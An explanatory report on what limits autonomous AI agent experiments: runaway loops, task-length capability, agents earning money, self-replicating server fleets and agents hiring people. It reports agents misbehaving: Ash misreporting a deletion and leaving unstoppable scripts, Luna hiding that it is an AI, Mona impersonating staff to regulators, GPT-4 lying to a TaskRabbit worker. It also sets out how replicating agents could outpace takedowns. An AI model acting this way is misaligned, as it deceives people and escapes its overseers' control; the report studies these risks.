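Agents that talk to one another can use up resources without anyone intending it. When Ratliff joked to HurumoAI's agents about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using $30 of API credit before he shut them down. Each message in a shared chat can prompt replies from the other agents, and none of them had a reason to stop. The sum was small because Ratliff noticed, but eight hours at the same rate while he slept would have cost $120.

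Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tried to produce such loops in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers probed agents that ran around the clock on isolated virtual machines, with email and accounts on the chat service Discord. The agents used OpenClaw, the same software as in CRUX #1. By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention, and it can run cron jobs (tasks scheduled for set times).

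A researcher who didn't own the agents made four attempts:

1. The researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes and finished properly.
2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and also to monitor that file. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete.
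3. Ash and another agent, Flux, compared notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
4. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a question. They continued for about an hour, and then ended the cron jobs that kept the exchange going.

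The conversations ended on their own, so they are weaker evidence of danger than the scripts, which would have run indefinitely. When the researcher asked Ash about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left the existing scripts running and offered to build a larger version. Ash also correctly diagnosed Flux's confusion but didn't intervene. An agent used as a monitor therefore needs explicit instructions for handling problems, as well as the ability to spot them.

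People can also stop an agent because they misread what is happening. Shapira and colleagues designed these tests after an earlier exchange in which Ash and Flux seemed stuck answering each other. The agents' owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to get the agents to write more.

An ordinary program can also use up a machine's resources. In the GutCheck run, a memory leak in Chrome crashed the agent's Mac, according to AI Daily Digest (2026). Memory and disk space are easy to leave out of an agent's budget because they don't appear on a bill.

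### An hour is not a fixed quantity

A time limit that was strict for one model may be generous for the next, because newer models can complete harder tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of this ability, METR's time horizon. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, tested AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has an even chance of success.

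On the current version of the test, METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the first Project Vend shop, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or roughly sevenfold growth per year. In early 2025, an experimenter could expect an agent to fail on most software projects that would take a skilled person two working days. A year later, the best model would succeed on about half of them, at least when they resembled METR's tasks.

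METR describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long an agent can work alone. It says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An eight-hour limit therefore doesn't rule out a task that takes a person 16 hours. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Those tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work.

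*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published in November 2026, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

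Others have questioned the time horizon figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would change the doubling time by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so part of the early growth in horizons took less improvement in AI than it seemed to. The rise from 60 minutes to 16 hours lies above that range, where difficulty does increase with length.

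Naam's broader objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. He bases this on data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google. His argument is somewhat reassuring for an experimenter whose agent runs a shop, because finding customers is much messier than METR's tasks. But METR's figures are more relevant to writing a script that contacts thousands of people, which is a well-defined software task.

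### Deadlines and long sleeps

A limit on run time may also change how an agent behaves. An agent that knows when its run ends has less reason to protect its reputation as the end approaches, because complaints made after the run can do it little harm. The GutCheck agent made all six of its price changes in the second half of its 24-hour run. This is consistent with its conduct worsening as the deadline neared, but the agent may have been reacting to poor sales, and changing a price harms nobody by itself. Running the same agent with deadlines of a day and a week would help to separate the two explanations.

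There is better evidence that agents waste time. In Bottleneck Labs' later run, the Muse agent slept for more than 40 of its 72 hours. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents very rarely used heartbeats (the half-hourly prompts) or cron jobs to pursue goals on their own, and kept asking for instructions even after being told to act autonomously. Ratliff found that HurumoAI's agents generally couldn't keep working without prompting.

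Sleep reduces the harm an agent can do, but it makes a run without incidents less informative. An agent that sleeps for 40 of its 72 hours has shown at most 32 hours of good behaviour. The number of actions it took is a better measure than run time of how thoroughly the experiment tested it. An agent that chooses when to wake may also do most of its work at night, when a problem is likely to go unnoticed for longest.

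### What continues after a stop

Shutting down the loop prevents the model from making new decisions. It doesn't undo the earlier ones, and some of their effects need separate attention:

- Sent messages: recipients may read and act on them weeks later. The experimenter can send a correction, but this takes up more of their time.
- Published software: the CRUX #1 app was still in the App Store when Kapoor and colleagues described the experiment. Withdrawing an app stops new downloads but doesn't remove it from phones that already have it.
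- Contracts: the obligations remain, and stopping the agent can make them harder to meet if nobody else knows what it promised.
- Open accounts: subscriptions renew, and anyone who has the password or a working key can still log in.
- Scheduled jobs: a cron job can keep running after the model stops, because a separate program starts it. Deleting the agent's virtual machine ends the jobs on that machine, but not those the agent set up with an outside web host or mail service. A job that calls the model can even start the agent again.

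An agent's own report is a poor guide to what it has left behind. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash wiped its local mail set-up and said the secret was gone, but Ash's owner logged in to the mail provider's website and found the email still there.

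## Earned income and donations

If an agent has to pay its own running costs, its starting money limits how much it can buy. It also limits how long the agent can run, because the agent stops when the money is gone, even if everyone has forgotten about it. Income weakens both limits, and an agent that earns enough to pay its bills can keep running without anyone deciding to fund it further.

### How long $600 lasts

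sami openlife (2026), in *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget*, describes a run that began on 27 March 2026. An agent called Sami had $600 and 27 days to become self-supporting, and its computing cost $12 to $15 a day. With no income, $600 lasts 40 to 50 days at that rate. If an agent starts with *M*, spends *C* a day and has an income of *I* a day, and *I* is less than *C*, its money lasts this many days:

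*M* / (*C* − *I*)

A steady income of $5 or $15 a day would make a large difference to Sami:

| Steady income | Costs of $12 a day | Costs of $15 a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 days | 40 days |
| $5 a day | 86 days | 60 days |
| $15 a day | Never runs out, and gains $3 a day | Never runs out, and stays at $600 |

Extra income matters most near break-even, where an agent's expected income covers the full cost of running it. If an agent starts with $600 and costs $15 a day to run, an income of $10 a day makes the money last 120 days, and an income of $14 a day makes it last 600. Without income, the agent would need to start with $9,000 to run for 600 days.

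Income is rarely steady. If an agent only breaks even on average, and its good and bad weeks come at random, a bad run will eventually use up its savings. To last indefinitely, it needs to earn more than it spends on average. But one lucky month early on can give it a reserve that lasts for years.

Break-even matters less if the experimenter pays for inference separately, as in the AI Village. The run then continues whether or not the agent earns anything, and the agent can spend its earnings on other things. An agent earning $5 a day would have $1,825 to spend after a year, even though its earnings covered less than half its running costs.

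### From a sponsor's money to its own

Qu and colleagues call an agent that supports itself without people's continuing involvement a "self-sovereign agent". They want people to prepare for such agents, but don't recommend building them. They describe four levels of independence:

1. A tool-assisted agent depends on a sponsor for its accounts, computing and money.
2. An economically self-sustained agent holds its own money and breaks even, but still runs on one host or through an account tied to somebody's identity.
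3. A replication-persistent agent can also rent new servers, copy its keys and memory to them, and carry on there.
4. A fully self-sovereign agent can also change its own strategies, tools and code, test the changes and undo any that make things worse.

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, is at least equal to its operating costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

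- Inference is the cost of running the model.
- Tools are outside services that the agent pays to use.
- Cloud is the rent for servers and storage.
- Transactions are the fees for cryptocurrency payments.
- Retries are the inference and service charges wasted on failed attempts.

The formula has no term for stock, advertising or refunds, so an agent running a shop would have to earn more than it implies.

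An agent can also reach break-even by cutting its costs, so an experimenter who wants to know how close it is to supporting itself has to track its costs as well as its sales. The CRUX #1 agent cut the income it would have needed from $840 a day to $72 a day by changing how it waited for Apple's decision. Qu and colleagues also mention MiniMax M2.5, a model that its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run.

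Whoever controls the host can easily shut down an agent at level 2, however much money it has. An experimenter who runs the agent on their own server can still do this after it breaks even, but can no longer count on it running out of money.

At level 3, shutting down one server isn't enough. Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence is that the agent starts new copies faster than others take them down:

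λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

The agent's income limits the left-hand side, because each copy costs money. Suppose an agent with Sami's costs earns $5 a day more than it spends. A copy needs $360 to $450 for its first month, which takes the agent 72 to 90 days to save. Someone who found and closed one copy every two months could stop it from spreading. With a surplus of $500 a day, it could pay for a new copy every day, and stopping the spread by closing copies one at a time would be much harder.

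### Replies to the sceptics

One objection is that developers have no reason to build an agent they can't control, since they might lose the profits. Qu and colleagues reply that platforms often suspend accounts or change their rules, so an agent that depends less on any one platform may earn money more reliably. They add that some people would release such an agent simply as an experiment.

Their discussion of wallets makes the commercial danger seem less immediate, though. They describe copies that each keep their own money, copies that share a wallet with the developer, and copies that pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first. With a shared wallet, the developer can withdraw the money the copies need to keep running, so at first the people with the most to gain from these agents would also be able to stop them.

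Qu and colleagues respond to the objection that agents can't earn enough by arguing that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time, and that models are getting cheaper to run. This is true, but cheaper models also help an agent's competitors. If thousands of agents can do the same job for a dollar, customers won't pay much more than a dollar for it, so falling costs help an agent break even only if the prices it can charge fall more slowly.

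Qu and colleagues doubt that legal liability will deter people from releasing such agents, as others expect. They argue that liability works only if the law can find an owner, and that some people would act anonymously or not care. This argument is much weaker for the experiments described here, because a named laboratory that rents a shop or holds a developer account is easy to find. Qu and colleagues also reject the claim that a handful of self-supporting agents wouldn't matter, pointing out that early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects.

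### What agents could earn from freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects well enough to satisfy a client. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed it from 240 projects that freelancers had done through the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

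When the index launched in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

These scores allow a rough estimate of earnings. The 240 projects are worth $143,991 in total, or about $600 each. The calculation below assumes that clients pay the full price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, and that an agent is equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive projects. The budget is the most the evaluators let the agent spend on a project.

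| Agent | Share of projects accepted | Expected pay per attempt | Maximum budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | 2.5% | $15 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

On these assumptions, Opus 4.8 would break even if it spent its whole budget every time. Fable 5 succeeds almost twice as often but has a budget three times as large, so to break even it would have to keep its average spending below about $95 per project. Both may well do better than the table suggests, because the evaluators set the budgets high enough that agents would not reach them on too many projects. The RLI is therefore weaker evidence than it once was for critics who argue that agents can't cover their costs.

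But an agent in the RLI doesn't have to find customers. It receives a brief and all the files, and Scale Labs left out work that requires direct contact with the client. A freelancer whose clients rejected five out of six projects would soon have trouble finding work. The agents' early successes were also mostly in audio, images, report writing and data retrieval, and if those jobs pay less than $600, the table overstates earnings. On the other hand, an agent that could tell in advance which jobs it would do well could decline the others and lose much less money.

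An agent might also get paid for unacceptable work. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, although the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as a judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. Clients who check work hastily, or have another agent check it, might therefore pay for work that human experts would have rejected. Part of the agent's income would then come from harm to third parties.

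A short run wouldn't restrict an agent to small jobs. The Center for AI Safety found that agents didn't do worse on projects that took professionals longer. Current models finish some jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't do others that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

### Sami's first four days

Sami had to find its own work. It ran on a Claude Opus model in OpenClaw, and by its fourth day it had spent about $60 and earned nothing. According to sami openlife, it tried these sources of income:

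- Bounties for fixing code: it submitted four pieces of work, worth up to $375 in total, but the project's page then disappeared.
- A marketplace for agents: it made four bids of about $30 each and was still waiting for answers. Each job had 16 to 29 competing bids.
- Paid promotion on X: the tasks required 1,000 followers, and Sami had none.
- Articles: it published 17. The 14 on one site drew 35 views in total.
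- A job application: it used a free mail service, whose messages went to spam.

Competition on the marketplace holds down an agent's income. If every bidder for a $30 job has the same chance of winning, each bid earns $1 to $1.76 on average. At that rate, Sami would have had to bid on roughly 7 to 15 jobs a day to cover its computing costs, even if doing the work added no further costs.

The post's break-even income of $24 a day is too high if computing was Sami's only expense. It is close to $540 divided by 23 days, so it is more like a daily allowance. Spending $15 a day, Sami would have reached its deadline with about $195 left.

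These are the account's own figures, and four days is too short to tell how much articles or bounties can bring in. The post ends with a cryptocurrency wallet address and says that every cent extends the agent's life. An agent that can't sell anything can still ask for donations, which don't require it to finish any work.

### Two charity appeals

The AI Village has tried fundraising twice. In 2025, its agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, or $1,984 altogether, according to AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*. Four agents ran for about two hours a day over 30 days, raising roughly $8 per agent-hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, held a question-and-answer session and sent out a press release. Another agent was collecting approval points on Reddit so it could post there, but Reddit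 suspended it as a bot.

The 2026 agents were much more capable but raised only $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes this mainly to the loss of the audience. Most of the 2025 donations came from people watching the agents, and fewer people were excited to follow them the second time. The chat was also closed, so visitors could no longer prod and help the agents as they had in 2025. An appeal run by AI agents had also lost some of its novelty.

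The agents advertised mostly to other AI agents. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The agent on GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, compared with hundreds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the year before. The agents also produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but their work reached few people who might donate.

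Tekofsky warns against treating the two appeals as a controlled comparison, since the models, the chat and the outside world had all changed. The appeals do show that a better model doesn't necessarily raise more money. The sums were also small compared with the cost of the project. The Village's computing later cost $10,000 a month, and $510 would have paid for about a day and a half at that rate.

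### Persuading donors who are already listening

Agents can be very good at asking for money once they are in a conversation with someone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders. In one, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, paid £140 an hour, held 1,020 text conversations to raise real donations for Save the Children. AI systems doing the same task were more than three times as effective.

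In the other experiments, which measured changes in political opinions, the AI's advantage seems to come from the length and speed of its messages. Elite competitive debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. They didn't repeat this test with donations. If the result also holds for donations, an experimenter could make an agent less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its messages, without reducing the number of people it contacts.

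The people in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the first experiment. An agent working in public first has to get someone to read its message. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents had only 11 genuine visitors between them, and most experimental agents so far have had similarly small audiences. If one visitor in 100 gives $10, then eleven visitors bring in $1.10 on average, and an agent that is three times as persuasive gets $3.30. With 100,000 visitors, the same improvement raises the total from $10,000 to $30,000.

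### Truth Terminal

One agent that did find an audience is Truth Terminal, also known as Terminal of Truths, a chatbot by the researcher Andy Ayrey. It posts on X, often about how ideas spread, and runs on a version of the open model Llama that Ayrey trained further on conversations with a modified Claude Opus. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes the chatbot's freedom to post as limited.

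In October 2024, the agent's posts inspired strangers to create a cryptocurrency token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. The agent became a millionaire on 20 October, according to *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (Lazar, 2024). That month, the Daily Dot quoted a post saying that the investor Marc Andreessen had sent the agent $50,000 in Bitcoin three months earlier. The same post valued the token at $150 million, but that was the total value of all the tokens, most of which belonged to other people.

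On these figures, the agent's holdings grew to at least 20 times what Andreessen had given it. At Sami's higher rate of $15 a day, $1 million would pay for more than 180 years of computing. The agent didn't have to sell anything or find clients, and the experimenter couldn't have used its past earnings to predict the windfall. Anyone could have created the token without asking Ayrey or the agent.

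A million dollars in a new token is worth less than a million dollars in a bank, because selling a large holding quickly can push the price down. Even at a tenth of the quoted value, though, the agent would have had $100,000, twice Andreessen's gift. That money would have come from whoever bought the tokens, and they could lose most of it if the price later fell, so a windfall like this can harm strangers before the agent spends any of it. Lazar compares the affair partly to a pump-and-dump, a scheme in which people talk up an asset to sell it to others at a high price.

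Who could move the money matters a great deal for safety, and the headline value doesn't show this. Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing a cryptocurrency wallet as well as its social media account, yet they count it as only a partial form of self-sovereign agent. If a person must sign every payment, the windfall makes that person richer and the agent can use it only with their agreement, whereas an agent that alone holds the key can spend the whole amount.

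Truth Terminal is also famous because it succeeded. People don't write articles about agents whose posts nobody read, so an experimenter can't use its story to estimate how likely a windfall is. Qu and colleagues note that most agents with wallets depend on a single way of making money, usually tokens of this kind, and that a change in a platform's rules can end that income.

### Servers that rent more servers

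If an agent did have a reliable income, it could spend the money on copies of itself. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built a system that works this way, although it uses fixed rules instead of a language model. Each node is a rented server that shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every 12 hours it checks its funds and applies these rules in order:

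1. If its lease has less than two days left, it sends its Bitcoin to the richest node it knows of and lets the lease run out.
2. If the lease has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
3. If it could pay for a new node and still afford about 90 days of its own rent, it rents another server, installs the program there and passes on 40% of its remaining Bitcoin.
4. Otherwise it waits.

Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the real program on a private Bitcoin network with an imitation of SporeStack, a company that rents servers for Bitcoin. In these tests, no node rented a server from SporeStack itself or earned money from a user. At SporeStack's actual prices, a node would need to earn €3.27 a day to break even.

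In a run without income, €10,000 paid for 33 nodes. They all started within the first 25 simulated days, and the last one stopped on day 153. A single node that never copied itself could have run for more than eight years on the same money. Copying used up the money much sooner without increasing the total running time it could buy. A fixed sum still limits a system that copies itself, but an experimenter who expects the money to last for years may find dozens of copies running in the first month.

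With simulated income, the fleet ran for 510 simulated days, until the computer hosting it crashed. It had between 40 and 80 nodes most of the time, and started 268 and lost 190 over the whole run. Dogariu and Pouwelse had set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half of all payments. The run therefore showed that the copying works when someone supplies plenty of money, but did not test whether anyone would. Storage on the fleet cost €241 per terabyte a month, about ten times the commercial price, so customers would have to value being able to store files that ordinary companies refuse to host.

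Every node in the system checks the same code repository once a minute and installs whatever it finds there, so whoever controls the repository can change or stop the entire fleet at once, however fast it makes copies. Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence doesn't account for this weakness. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to replace this arrangement with a vote, which would remove the simplest way to shut the fleet down. SporeStack supplies all the servers, so a price rise or a refusal of service would affect every node.

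The nodes differed in one inherited setting, caution, which determined how much money a node had to keep after making a copy. Less cautious nodes made copies about 50% faster while income was coming in, and didn't die more often when it stopped. A safety limit that slows copying could become rarer in the same way if copies can differ in how strictly they apply it. However, the income in this test was unusually generous, and longer periods without money might have favoured caution.

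### Poor averages and rare successes

Most of the evidence suggests that small budgets still limit agents because agents lose money. Neither Sami's first four days nor Bottleneck Labs' seven-agent run brought in any money from customers. The Village's donations were small and went to charity. Project Vend's shop became profitable, but it had an office full of customers and a company that handled its deliveries. An experimenter who gives a typical agent $300 for a month can reasonably expect it to have less than that at the end.

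The objection is that typical results are a poor guide to rare ones. Suppose 100 agents each start with $300. Ninety-nine earn nothing, and one receives $1 million. The typical agent can spend $300, but the average is $10,300. An experimenter who studied a random 50 of these agents would have an even chance of seeing no income, and might conclude that the starting amount was a firm limit.

Whether the risk of a windfall is acceptable also depends on how many agents are running. If the chance is 1% in each run, an invented figure since nobody knows the true rate, a single experimenter will probably never see a windfall. But if 100 experimenters each run one agent, and their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent gets one.

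The risk varies between agents, though. Truth Terminal had a large audience and a wallet that strangers could pay into. Sami had a wallet but no audience, and the agent in CRUX #1 had no reason to seek either. An agent with a prepaid card but no account for receiving money can't collect donations, however popular it becomes, unless it opens an account or persuades someone to hold the money for it. Both views can therefore be right about different experiments. The starting amount is a good guide to what an obscure agent that can't take payments can spend, but a poor guide for a popular agent with its own wallet.

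Low earnings can also push an agent towards harmful ways of making money. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent optimising for revenue may drift towards spam or fraud if it pays better than honest work, even if the developer did not intend this. They expect alignment training, which shapes a model's goals and values, to reduce this risk but not remove it. The Qwen agent's unsolicited invoices brought in no money, so its accounts would not have revealed the problem.

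A slow approach to break-even is harder to notice than a windfall, which is easy to see if the experimenter checks the balance. If an agent with Sami's costs starts to earn $15 a day, or about $450 a month, that is enough to keep its money from ever running out. The income may look like a modest success, but an experimenter who was relying on the money running out to end the run needs to set an end date instead.

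## Hiring and persuading people to help

An agent may also get money, accounts and contacts from people who already have them. Human helpers also bring things that are not listed among the resources an agent is given. They have bodies, so they can unlock a shop or assemble furniture. They have a legal identity, so they can sign a contract or pass the identity checks that stop an agent. Other people trust them, and they can often tell when a plan makes no sense.

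Experimenters sometimes supply the agent's helpers. In Project Vend, according to the prompt Anthropic published, staff at Andon Labs could restock or inspect the agent's vending machine for an hourly fee. These helpers knew about the experiment and charged a known price. Experimenters have much less control when the agent finds its own helpers.

An agent can pay for help or ask for a favour. A spending cap limits only paid help. At $20 an hour, $300 buys only 15 hours of work, but the agent can ask for a favour just by sending a message. In either case, the helper may not know that an AI is asking, and so can't consider this when deciding whether to help.

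### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, has gone furthest in letting agents employ people. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, leased a San Francisco shop for three years at $7,500 a month. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that they gave an agent called Luna a debit card and $100,000, and told it to build a profitable business with the money.

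Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, it set the shop's prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and stocked books, candles and games. It manages the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras.

The agent, Luna, began hiring almost at once. The website Claw Times reports that within five minutes Luna had created profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, uploaded the company's articles of incorporation and posted a job listing. The articles showed that a real company was hiring, and Luna had them only because Andon Labs had registered the company. More than 100 people applied. Luna interviewed about 20 by video call with its camera off, and offered some of them work after a single conversation of 5 to 15 minutes.

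The listing didn't mention that an AI ran the shop, and Luna didn't always tell applicants unless they asked. When Andon Labs questioned this, Luna replied that it was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones. When one applicant remarked that he couldn't see the interviewer's face, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

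Luna hired three people. One of them, Felix Johnson, told reporters that he had been wary because of AI scams in recruitment. Moneywise reports that he was impressed and "a little jarred" after the interview.

The shop lost money from the start. Early on, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, according to Good Morning America. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Luna also applied for credit, which could have let it spend more than $100,000 without earning anything. After four months the shop had lost $62,000. Rent for that period comes to $30,000, which would be about half the loss if Andon Labs counts rent.

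As manager, Luna approved every request for time off, according to Entrepreneur, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. When an employee asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it by Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. It also messaged staff late at night and posted one employee's salary in a public Slack channel, neither of which a spending cap could have prevented.

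In August 2026, people at Andon Labs dismissed an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, after reviewing a recommendation from the AI agent Luna. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. It recommended dismissal after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Andon Labs wrote that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), but that description overstates Luna's role.

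Andon Labs benefits from publicity, which is a reason to be careful with its account. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the shop as having no clear purpose beyond marketing the start-up. But employees have described much the same manager to the press. Kaia Rivera said she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. In Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI*, another employee said it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". Their accounts suggest that Luna depends heavily on its staff's judgement.

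The staff can't always fill in for the agent. Two doctors who visited in June found the agent, Luna, offline. The employee on duty couldn't sell them anything because nobody had authorised the staff to take payments. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

By September the shop had still not made a profit and seemed to have few customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a visit by the local news site SFGate, reports no customers and fast losses. The founders plan to keep the shop open for the full three years. At the average rate of loss over its first four months, the remaining $38,000 would last about ten weeks, although some early costs won't recur. Andon Labs would then have to put in more money or abandon the plan. Running out of money is therefore a poor way to end an experiment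 that has a lease and employees.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Mona read the lease and drew up a list of tasks, including registering the food business. It got permits for food handling and outdoor seating. It advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed and hired two baristas.

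The café took 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks. Over a quarter of this came from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

By mid-May, sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the budget remained, according to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*. Futurism blames needless supplies, including 3,000 rubber gloves. But Mona's list also included a $13,000 deposit. If that came out of the budget, it accounts for most of the roughly $16,000 Mona had spent.

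The baristas caught some of Mona's mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, describes a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", where the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers.

Mona also harmed people outside the café. It impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Limits on its credentials didn't prevent this, because it had its own email account and knew real names from hiring people. Its application to the police for outdoor seating included a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*. The baristas had at least agreed to work for the café, but the regulators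 and police hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

The early interest has faded. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, inference alone cost at least as much as the café took in.

### A gym, a forum, a park and a CAPTCHA

Agents have also recruited people for single tasks. Andon Labs asked its office agent, Bengt, to get a small gym assembled on the office roof. Bengt had unrestricted access to a bank account but needed a person to do the physical work. Progkids reports that Bengt first tried TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and received eight rejections. By the end of the week it had found a worker. Bengt phoned him with instructions, watched him through a camera, paid him and left a good review. It didn't tell him that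 it was an AI or that it was watching, so he hadn't agreed to either. Andon Labs' own account, *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, counts the nondisclosure among Bengt's mistakes.

In the GutCheck run, the agent only had to ask a favour of Jeffrey Roberts, the support-group founder, who replied to its first email within a few hours and later agreed to post about the app. Bottleneck Labs was so surprised by his help that it added an apology to him in its report. A bot check had blocked the agent, as intended, but this made no difference because Roberts already had an account. His post was probably more effective than one from the agent would have been, since members had reason to trust the founder's recommendation. He would also be the one they complained to if the app disappointed them.

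The AI Village's agents organised an event in San Francisco in 2025 to celebrate a piece of interactive fiction they had written, and 23 people came. According to Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village*, the agents failed to secure a venue in time and held it in Dolores Park. The post mentions a human facilitator, recruited by the agents the day before, only in a timeline that Kokotajlo labels as fan fiction. This detail is therefore less certain than the attendance, which he also gives in the main text. The event depended on people choosing to come without payment.

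In the best-known case, from 2023, ARC Evals tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI. The model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The worker asked, partly as a joke, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model had written in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, so it claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then helped.

This agent was much less independent than Luna or Bengt, since a researcher operated the web browser on the model's instructions. The episode shows that a model could come up with the lie, but not that it could have organised the whole task alone. The worker asked the right question, but asking didn't protect anyone because he had no way to check the answer.

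### Platforms where agents hire people

Some companies now offer human labour directly to agents. On RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, agents can hire people for deliveries, in-person checks and other physical tasks. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026), the site connects agents with hundreds of thousands of people. That figure is weak evidence of use, because people can sign up out of curiosity and never receive a job. The number of completed, paid tasks would be a much better measure.

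There is better evidence that agents can hire through ordinary services. Luna found its employees through job sites meant for human employers, and they have confirmed to reporters that they work for it. It also found decorators on Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, then phoned them with instructions and paid them. The GutCheck agent ordered its 50 app testers from TestFi for about $2 each.

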